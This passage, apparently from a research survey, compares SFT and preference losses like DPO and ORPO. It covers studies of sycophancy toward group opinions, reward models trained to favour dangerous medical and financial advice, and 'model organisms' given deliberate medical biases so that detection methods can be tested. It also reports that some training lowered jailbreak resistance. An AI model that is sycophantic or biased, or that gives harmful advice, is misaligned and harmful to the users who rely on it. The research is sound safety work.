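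The result is surprising because both successful objectives are so close to SFT. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and ORPO's comparison term had a weight of 0.05, which puts ω at about 0.95. In the formula Vennemeyer and colleagues print, SFT raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength of 1. The comparison term adds at most 0.05 to that, and lowers the rejected answer's log-probability with a strength of at most 0.05.

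Pure imitation and pure comparison both produced drift, but a mixture with about 5% comparison did not. Anyone who tested only SFT and DPO would have concluded that the loss has little effect on character. But the mixture result comes from a single mixing weight, and all six objectives shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. A sweep of ω between 0.9 and 1 is needed before anyone relies on the finding.

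The rejected answers also complicate the explanation, because Vennemeyer and colleagues deliberately included unsafe ones, which gave ORPO and DPO safety information that SFT did not receive. That information can't be enough by itself, since the DPO model drifted despite having it, but ORPO's benefit may still depend on it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ORPO weakened safety more than SFT did when the training data was harmful, so its protective effect on harmless data looks like an interaction between the loss and the data.

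### Teaching a model the opinions of a group

Some developers want a model that can represent the views of a particular group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four models on opinions from Pew surveys of 13 American groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model turned each survey question into a casual message from a user and wrote short replies arguing for each possible answer. The chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply for a different one.

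SFT used only the chosen replies, and DPO used the pairs. Four models and 13 groups gave 52 matched comparisons. The main test was whether a model gave the highest probability to replies expressing the group's most common answer, on 260 to 265 new questions. Averaged over models and groups, the rate was about 40% before training, 45% after SFT and 47% after DPO. DPO had the larger gain in 83% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. Half of SFT's eight wins came from one model, OLMo-3-7B.

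Questions on which two groups disagree show more clearly what each loss taught.

| Training | Picks its own group's answer | Picks the other group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO made the other group's answer less likely, and SFT did not. This is expected from the two losses, because the rejected replies often argue for what another group believes, and only DPO trains the model to make them less likely. The test also favours DPO because it ranks ready-made replies by their probability, which is close to what DPO trains. A model can rank answers well without writing good ones, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure which opinions the models express when they write their own replies.

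The researchers used the models' own writing to measure side effects. Each model commented on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong. A second model rated how much each comment hedged, how warmly it affirmed the poster and how far it accepted the poster's version of events. SFT reduced hedging in all 52 cases, by more than one point on a five-point scale. It also reduced affirmation in 81% of cases and increased acceptance of the poster's version in nearly all. DPO changed all three ratings only slightly.

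Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference model keeps it near the starting point. Another possible explanation is how the data was built. The replies had to take a side in two to five sentences, and a filter removed any that hedged. SFT therefore trained the model thousands of times to write blunt, one-sided replies. In DPO's pairs, both replies were equally blunt, so the comparison rewarded only the difference in opinion. If this is right, the side effects depend on what the chosen and rejected replies have in common as well as on the loss.

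Results were less consistent on facts than on style. In one test, the researchers measured how much accuracy a model lost when a user asserted a wrong answer or cast doubt on the right one. In another, they counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one after the user simply objected to it. For three of the four base models, DPO did better than SFT on both tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO did worse on both, and 23.3% of answers changed from right to wrong, compared with 18.2% after SFT.

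The comparison has two weaknesses. The learning rate for SFT was twice the rate for DPO, which could explain some of SFT's larger side effects, but probably not its smaller gain in opinion match. Zhao and colleagues also trained each model only once. Agreement across four base models makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the 52 comparisons share questions and base models, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent experiments.

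### Harmful advice in reward models and language models

When the chosen answers are harmful, a preference loss should teach a model to prefer harm. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far such a preference spreads. They generated 1,000 pairs of medical answers and 1,000 pairs of financial answers. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but dangerous one, which they labelled as chosen. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, and the chosen answer says there is usually no need to go to the emergency department.

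Two reward models, the networks that score answers in RLHF, were trained on the pairs. The two chat models they were built from were also trained on the pairs, once with SFT on the dangerous answers and once with DPO. All the trained models were then tested on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice, written by a different language model. The table shows how often each model favoured the dangerous answer.

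| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, medical data | Llama-3.1-8B, financial data | Qwen3-8B, medical data | Qwen3-8B, financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Chat model after SFT | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Chat model after DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model after training | 87.6% | 95.5% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

Only the reward models came to prefer dangerous advice almost everywhere, although they had started with essentially no such preference. Among the chat models, DPO produced a stronger preference for harm than SFT with the Llama backbone, by 13 to 15 points, but a weaker one with the Qwen backbone, by about 16 points.

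The reward models' greater vulnerability can't be attributed cleanly to the loss, because their loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as DPO's and differs only in the score it uses. A reward model's score starts from everything the model has already learned. Before training, Llama's reward model scored sound answers about 37 points higher than the alternatives on the test pairs. If the gap on the training pairs was similar, reversing the labels made the initial loss about 37 per pair, and the gradient with respect to the score gap stayed near its maximum until the ranking had nearly flipped.

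DPO measures only changes relative to the reference model, so its training signal can weaken while the chat model still ranks the sound answer first. The test in the table scores chat models by average log-probability per token, without a reference model, so it may miss much of what DPO changed. The reward models also had a different starting point, because they had already trained on 26 million preference pairs.

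In the ranking test, DPO made Llama favour dangerous answers more strongly than SFT did, but only the SFT models wrote harmful replies. Puri and Prakash asked the chat models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge look for harmful replies. The SFT models gave them 1.2% to 8% of the time, and the DPO models gave none in 800 replies. The choice of questions explains part of this difference. Even Llama's reward models preferred the harmful answer only 17% and 37% of the time on pairs written for the same eight questions, so the harm carried over less fully to questions like these than to requests for advice.

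As a control, Puri and Prakash trained Llama's reward model with the same loss and settings as before on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. The model's average score gap in favor of sound advice shrank from 37 points to 3, but it still preferred the sound answer in about 90% of pairs. Training compressed the scores in both cases, but only the harmful labels reversed the model's preference.

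One effect of the loss was consistent across both chat models. Puri and Prakash measured the angle between the network's internal representations of the two answers in each pair. In Llama the angle began at 19 degrees. DPO, which compares the two answers, widened it to between 51 and 56 degrees, while SFT, which trains the network to imitate one of them, narrowed it to 8 or 9 degrees. Qwen changed in the same directions, but by less. The effect on behaviour was not consistent, since DPO increased the preference for harm more than SFT in one model and less in the other.

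### Installing a bias on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes create a "model organism", a model given a known flaw so that they can test methods for detecting it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients, regardless of the clinical evidence. A good model organism shows the flaw but otherwise resembles the original model, so the experiment measures how much each loss changes the model beyond the intended biases.

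The data were multiple-choice questions, and training covered only the final answer. SFT trained the model to imitate the biased choice, while the preference loss trained it to favour that choice over another option. Under both losses, extra examples with a different kind of patient taught the model not to apply the bias to everyone. Wang and colleagues also trained versions on an equal mixture of medical questions and ordinary chat. They compared only the models that had learned the bias without applying it to other patients.

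The table gives medical accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. The naturalness score measures how hard it was for a judge to distinguish the trained model's worked mathematics solutions from the original's. A score of 100 means the judge did no better than chance.

| Measure and bias | SFT | SFT + chat | DPO | DPO + chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy, age | 74.1 | 71.2 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
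| Medical accuracy, race | 89.1 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Medical accuracy, gender | 79.1 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Naturalness, age | 95.0 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 88.4 |
| Naturalness, race | 91.4 | 75.9 | 95.3 | 88.7 |
| Naturalness, gender | 94.2 | 78.5 | 96.3 | 93.5 |

Without chat data, DPO preserved 10 to 17 points more medical accuracy than SFT. Chat data made the worked solutions less natural under either loss, because the models picked up formatting habits, such as bullet points, from the chat examples. This drop seems to come from the data, but it was larger under SFT (15 or 16 points) than under DPO (3 to 9). The chat examples for SFT and DPO came from different datasets, so that difference may not be due to the loss alone.

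The interaction was less regular for medical accuracy. For the gender bias, chat data raised accuracy by almost 17 points under SFT and by less than 2 under DPO, where accuracy had little room to improve. For the other two biases, chat data slightly lowered accuracy under SFT and raised it under DPO.

To find out why DPO did less damage than SFT, Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT, explicitly tying it to the starting model. Medical accuracy changed by between −0.9 and 1.5 points, whereas DPO led by 9 to 12 points in the same comparison. This counts against the idea that DPO's reference model explains its smaller side effects, although they tried only one penalty strength. In the persona results of Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, a much smaller coefficient coincided with almost no drift, so a KL penalty may protect some properties and not others.

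The size of the weight changes remains a likely cause. To install the biases, SFT needed learning rates about ten times as high as those used for DPO. Wang and colleagues also scaled down the weight changes in finished DPO models. In one model with the age bias, scaling the changes to 80% of their size left the bias about as strong as before, and medical accuracy recovered towards its original level with further scaling down. They did not scale down the SFT models in their main comparison, so it's unclear how much of DPO's lead would remain if SFT changed the weights less.

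### Automated researchers and the claim that the objective is "the lever"

AI agents have tried many more training methods than human researchers could test by hand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance the method closed, combined over several benchmarks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

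The agents proposed 1,601 methods. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data, and concluded that "the objective is the lever that matters". Some of the agents' choices are consistent with this. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference training once it scored better. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference training, mostly DPO.

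However, an agent free to choose its method could do much more than replace SFT with a preference loss. The rules allowed it to edit the model's internal activations, change how the model picks its words or combine several techniques. A gap between restricted and unrestricted runs shows that the extra freedom was useful, but not which part of it helped. An unrestricted agent can also try more methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

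Differences between single runs also require caution. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time while agents worked on sycophancy. The complete system closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another. The researchers call the results suggestive because they ran each condition only once.

The clearest counterexample is deception, where the best method closed 82% of the gap with plain cross-entropy. It trained Gemma-2-2B on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the statement they contained was true, with target answers that affirmed the true statement and corrected the false one. The contrast between the paired examples taught the model to attend to truth, although the loss never compared a good answer with a bad one. The best human proposal for deception also used cross-entropy. Its author avoided preference training partly because Razin and colleagues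 had shown that DPO can reduce refusals.

Another experiment in the same work fixed the training method and let agents change only the data. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, after full alignment training, scored 72%. Changing the data can apparently have a large effect too. The restricted runs support the narrower claim that the agents benefited from a wider choice of methods in the setting Chen and colleagues tested.

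### Where the change occurs between SFT and preference training

Zhao et al. and Puri and Prakash compared only pure SFT with pure DPO, so we can't tell from their results, for example, whether DPO would still affect style less than SFT if its loss included a small imitation term.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about the settings in between, because their "DPO" loss included an SFT term with a weight of 0.5 (ω = 0.33). For the age bias, they also tried other weights. Each figure below is an average over 12 combinations of learning rate and training length. The original model chose the biased answer 30% of the time.

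| SFT weight λ | ω | Biased answers | Unreadable answers | Biased answers, with chat data | Unreadable answers, with chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 43% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 61% | 1.7% | 65% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 63% | 0.5% | 64% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.3% | 59% | 0.2% |

Without chat data, pure DPO mostly failed to install the bias. At high learning rates the model repeated a single token or stopped after a few words, and at low rates it wrote normally but did not learn the bias. Adding a small SFT term fixed both problems, and increasing it further had almost no effect.

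The threshold may be farther from pure preference training than ω = 0.09 suggests. With β at 0.05, DPO's initial push on the chosen answer is 0.025. If that answer is a single token, an SFT term with λ = 0.1 pushes four times as hard and supplies 80% of the total. In that case, the sweep jumps from no imitation to mostly imitation, and the threshold could lie anywhere in between. Testing weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03 would locate it better than testing another large value.

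With chat data, the threshold almost disappears, because pure DPO already installs the bias 60% of the time. The race bias follows a similar pattern, with SFT at λ = 0.5 raising the rate of biased answers by 48 points without chat data and by 11 points with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that varied chat examples keep the model writing coherently, which would make the SFT term less necessary. A sweep on the medical questions alone would have made SFT look essential to installing the bias, even though a broader dataset could have much of the same effect.

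### What the rejected answers contribute

SFT discards the rejected answers, which were opposing opinions in the study by Zhao and colleagues and sound advice in the reward-model study. Where a preference loss had a larger effect, the extra information in these answers could be the reason.

The medical biases are easier to interpret because the questions were multiple-choice, so the rejected option was already in the prompt for both SFT and DPO. Only DPO's loss explicitly made that option less likely. DPO's advantage in medical accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from training on extra text, though the difference in learning rates could still contribute.

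Of the six objectives in *Objective Matters*, conditional fine-tuning is closest to the control suggested earlier, in which a model imitates both good and bad answers under separate labels. If only information about unsafe answers mattered, this method should have protected the model about as well as ORPO did.

On GSM8K, attacks on the conditionally trained Llama model succeeded 9.5% of the time on average, compared with 8.5% after SFT and 6.8% after ORPO. Its persona drift was smaller than under SFT but did not disappear. Labeled unsafe examples therefore seem to explain at most part of ORPO's benefit. However, a jailbreak may weaken the label's influence, which would not affect a model trained without labels.

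## Comparisons that change the quality of the answer pairs

Researchers can also keep the loss fixed and change the answers being compared. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, gave one Llama 3.1 8B model the same DPO training on each of five public preference datasets. The model's average score over 14 benchmarks was 50.1 before DPO, 54.0 after training on the best dataset and 50.2 after training on the worst. Whether DPO helped depended on the dataset, although the datasets differ in size and subject as well as quality.

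A pair can be useful because the chosen answer is good or because that answer is clearly better than the rejected one. SFT can benefit only from the quality of the chosen answer, while a preference loss could also benefit from the gap between the two answers. Two groups tested which matters more for DPO, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions despite starting from the same model.

### Learning from two weak answers

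Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning the difference in quality, or "delta", between two answers that are both worse than its own. Imitating the better of the two may instead make the model worse.

In the simplest test, the researchers defined quality as the number of sections with a bold heading. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections per answer on average. They then trained copies of the model on answers with a fixed number of sections.

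| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers reduced the model's section count towards three. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with two-section rejected answers, raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. Switching from SFT to DPO added 77 sections when the rejected answers had two sections, but fewer than 2 when they had three, like the chosen answers, so the effect of the loss depended on the data.

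The result also shows a risk of training on these pairs. The model learned from them that more headings are better, but none of them included an answer with too many.

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Most of DPO's lead over SFT came from avoiding the damage of imitating weaker models, since DPO itself gained only 0.6 points.

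### Matching a recipe that used much stronger models

The large-scale experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before its preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had used GPT-4o to score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced the answers. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption for 80.5% of pairs.

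The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, results on AlpacaEval 2, and the average of three tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Higher is better in every column.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 89.2 |
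| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | Several models | 63.0 | 32.8 | 79.1 |

Training on the weak pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. However, Qwen 3B is weak only on average, and its scores vary widely by subject. It scores 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, about twice the starting model's 31.2%, so the starting model's rise to 42.6% after DPO may partly come from skills in the chosen answers. Llama 3B on GSM8K is a cleaner case because it scores 75.7%, slightly below the starting model's 76.0%, yet DPO on its answers raised accuracy to 81.5%.

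Changing the preference loss mattered less than changing the pairs. On the best weak pairs, SimPO averaged 62.4, one point below DPO, while DPO's results varied by about four points across the three weak datasets.

The safety results are less encouraging. The models still refused about 96% of plainly harmful requests, but most became easier to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen 3B pairs had this effect because the preferred answers came from Qwen 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, the source of the rejected answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pairs also lowered resistance, even though Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B. The researchers suspect that Tülu 3's prompts, which all these datasets share, are another cause.

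### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues used seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to build 21 datasets in which a larger model's answers were chosen over a smaller one's. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

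The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, mainly when it was low. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the starting model, gave smaller gains than expected from their lead. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the starting model, better answers added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the starting model, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from Qwen 3B beat SFT on answers from Qwen 72B. The comparison favours DPO somewhat, because the researchers used the best of several datasets for each model that supplied chosen answers, and because the starting model had already been trained with SFT on strong answers.

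A positive difference in quality between the paired answers is not always enough to improve the model, since two of the 21 datasets made it worse. Both paired the 72B model's answers with those of a 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement that similar answers can cause. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

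They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates inputs with a plane. Two teachers label the inputs, and the student learns to favour the better teacher's labels over the worse one's. On average, the update points in the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's direction. This difference points partly towards the correct answer whenever the better teacher is more accurate, even if the student is more accurate than both. The teachers' mistakes add noise, but in high dimensions this noise rarely aligns with the student's mistakes.

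In the paper's example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers can improve the student. But the improvement can be tiny. If all three make unrelated mistakes, the formulas imply that the student's accuracy would peak at about 80.2%, and that much longer training would lower it towards 57%. The theorem explains why the direction can be right, but not why the language models gained as much as they did.

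### Weak pairs for mathematical reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, repeated the comparison on Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. For the weak pairs, they preferred s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's without checking any answers. For the strong pairs, they preferred correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far better reasoner, to its incorrect ones. SFT on the s1-7B solutions lowered the model's mathematics scores, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's raised them. DPO improved the model by a similar amount with either set of pairs.

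The researchers then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters. Although all the training problems were mathematical, mathematics scores hardly changed, while science and programming scores rose steadily. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the widening gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. On a five-point scale for step coherence (how well each step follows from the last), the chosen answers' lead grew from 0.96 to 2.08. But the chosen answers also improved in absolute terms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger gap from the effect of better chosen answers.

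The researchers also tested whether the useful difference within a pair is just that one final answer is right and the other is wrong. Nemotron-4B wrote all the solutions, and the researchers built pairs in four ways from the same 3,500 problems.

| Chosen over rejected | Science score |
|---|---|
| Correct over incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct over correct | 56.72% |
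| Incorrect over correct | 56.63% |

In mathematics, the starting model scored about 71.1% and the four trained models scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Pairs with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one gave the best result, but even the reversed pairs, with the incorrect answer chosen, improved the score. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That doesn't easily explain the gain from reversed pairs, unless the incorrect solutions were often better reasoned. In the bold-heading test, reversing the pairs was clearly harmful. The gain in mathematics could also come from some effect of DPO on these solutions that doesn't depend on which answer is labeled as chosen. Training on the same pairs with random labels would measure that effect.

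Choosing pairs by the quality of their reasoning gave more direct support. Training on the 5,000 pairs in which the preferred answer had the largest advantage over the rejected one in step coherence worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

### The case for good chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed.

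| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |

Improving the quality of the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points. These results aren't directly comparable, because the 10.7 points include the effects of both a better chosen answer and a wider quality gap between it and the fixed rejected answer.

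A more controlled experiment changed only the rejected answers. Widening the chosen answers' lead from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the score by 0.8. When the researchers instead kept the lead at about 3.5 and improved the chosen answers by 2.2 points, the score rose by 8.7. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than the size of their lead over the range tested.

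They also showed that one form of DPO is almost the same as SFT. Suppose the chosen answers are fixed and the model being trained writes a fresh rejected answer at every step. When β is small, DPO pushes every chosen answer up and every rejected answer down with nearly equal strength. The downward pushes cancel on average. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, pushing down the first lowers its score by 0.3 in 70% of draws, and pushing down the second raises the first one's score by 0.7 in 30% of draws. The total is zero. Only the push towards the chosen answers remains, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model:

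$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

A preference loss can act as a likelihood loss if the rejected answers come from the right source, and the experiment supports this. When trained on UltraFeedback's best answers, models scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with SFT and 37.6 with online DPO. The two methods differed by less than one point on four other benchmarks.

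Ordinary DPO with fixed rejected answers did not reduce to SFT in the same way. When both methods used the same best answers as targets and DPO used the worst answers as the rejected ones, DPO beat SFT on all five benchmarks, by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA and 3.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model evidently learned something from the rejected answers, even if their exact quality made little difference.

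### How far the two findings conflict

The two papers do genuinely conflict on one point. Pan and colleagues argue that one shouldn't expect DPO to make a model much better than its chosen answers, but Geng and colleagues repeatedly found that it did. For example, Qwen 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but the model trained on its answers scored 36.1. Pan and colleagues achieved almost exactly the same score with their best answers, though with far fewer prompts.

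Their own theory helps to explain how this can happen. If chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_c and π_r, they prove that the exact solution of DPO is:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table covers a prompt with one good answer and one bad one, and a starting model that gives the good answer 80% of the time. It shows how often the DPO solution gives the good answer when β is 1. SFT would give the good answer as often as it appears among the chosen answers, which is 60% or 90% of the time.

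| Share of rejected answers that are good | Chosen answers 60% good | Chosen answers 90% good |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 80%, as in the starting model | 60% | 90% |

When a weaker model writes the rejected answers, as in the top row, DPO can raise a model from 80% to 90% good answers, using chosen answers that are good only 60% of the time. When the starting model writes the rejected answers, as in the bottom row, the trained model can be no better than the chosen answers, and DPO matches SFT. Both claims can therefore be true, but for different sources of rejected answers. Smaller values of β move the model further in either direction, although real training stops well short of the exact solution.

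This doesn't explain why chosen quality dominated when Pan and colleagues used fixed rejected answers. Most of their pairs may already have had a large enough lead, since Geng and colleagues found that widening the lead beyond 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale achieved little. Alternatively, the lower-ranked chosen answers may have been much worse than the starting model's own, a range in which Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. The two studies used different scales, so neither explanation is certain. Scoring the starting model's answers and both sets of pairs with one judge would test them.

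The measured effect also depends on the benchmark. Improving the chosen answers raised scores most on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole replies, and by only about one point on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues drew their conclusion from an average dominated by tests that have correct answers.

The studies agree more than their titles suggest about the roles of loss and data. Imitation depends on how good the chosen answers are, while a preference loss can also use a consistent difference between the answers in each pair. The preference loss helps most when the available answers are no better than the model's own, and least when there are excellent answers to imitate.

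### Raters' taste for typical text and the loss of variety

Slocum and colleagues changed only the loss and restored some of the variety that models lose in preference training, which suggests that the objective is responsible for the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the lost variety to the data instead. They argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and that this preference would narrow a model's answers even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation.

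To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and helpfulness. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model. More typical answers received higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight of typicality was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07.

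These ratings clearly show the bias, but its cause is less certain. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could come from raters valuing good prose. AI judges may have a similar preference for typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

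The effect on a trained model follows from the standard RLHF solution. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times its log-probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the solution gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the reference model generates them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows what happens to the most typical joke.

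| Typicality bias α | β | γ | Probability of the most typical joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 95% |

The values of α here are only illustrative. The HelpSteer estimates use log-probability per token, but the formula uses total log-probability, so it can't use those estimates directly.

The rival account, which Zhang and colleagues trace to Xiao and colleagues, is that KL-regularised training amplifies whatever the majority prefers. This can happen without typicality bias, because a small β can turn an ordinary majority preference into near-certainty. But if people have no preference among several jokes, the same objective leaves the jokes' relative proportions unchanged. So the data must contain some preference, and β determines how strongly training amplifies it. Since γ depends on the ratio of α to β,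 typicality bias and the KL penalty interact, and there is no general answer to which is the real cause.

Neither raters' choices between pairs nor DPO's objective can explain the whole decline in diversity. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continue poems at each stage of its training and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two-thirds of the drop came before any preference loss. The SFT data are a plausible cause of that earlier drop. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset. In a study by Liu, described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

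Much of the lost variety is recoverable. Zhang and colleagues asked the DPO model for several poems at once, each with its probability, and diversity rose to about 30%. Training had made the model repetitive when asked for one poem, but it hadn't erased the alternatives. This way of prompting helps users, but the result doesn't favour either explanation, because either a biased dataset or an amplifying objective could have this effect.

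A better test would change the pairs and the loss separately. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) attributes the narrowing to alignment objectives but lists several remedies that change the data, such as DivPO, which favours good answers that are also rare. Researchers could train on ordinary pairs and on pairs whose chosen answers are no more typical than the rejected ones, using several values of β for each. If typicality bias is the main cause, balancing the pairs should preserve most of the variety even at a small β. If variety still disappears, the objective must be amplifying other preferences.

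## Experiments that vary loss and data together: values and forgetting

Researchers have come closest to a crossed experiment on loss and data in studies of the opinions models express and the old skills they forget.

### Mixing the opinions of two groups

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the balance of opinions in the training data and the sequence of losses. They took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, and kept those where two groups' most common answers differ. They compared Democrats with Republicans, groups that differ in education, and groups that differ in religion. A language model wrote 25 rewordings of each training question. They made 11 versions of the data, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

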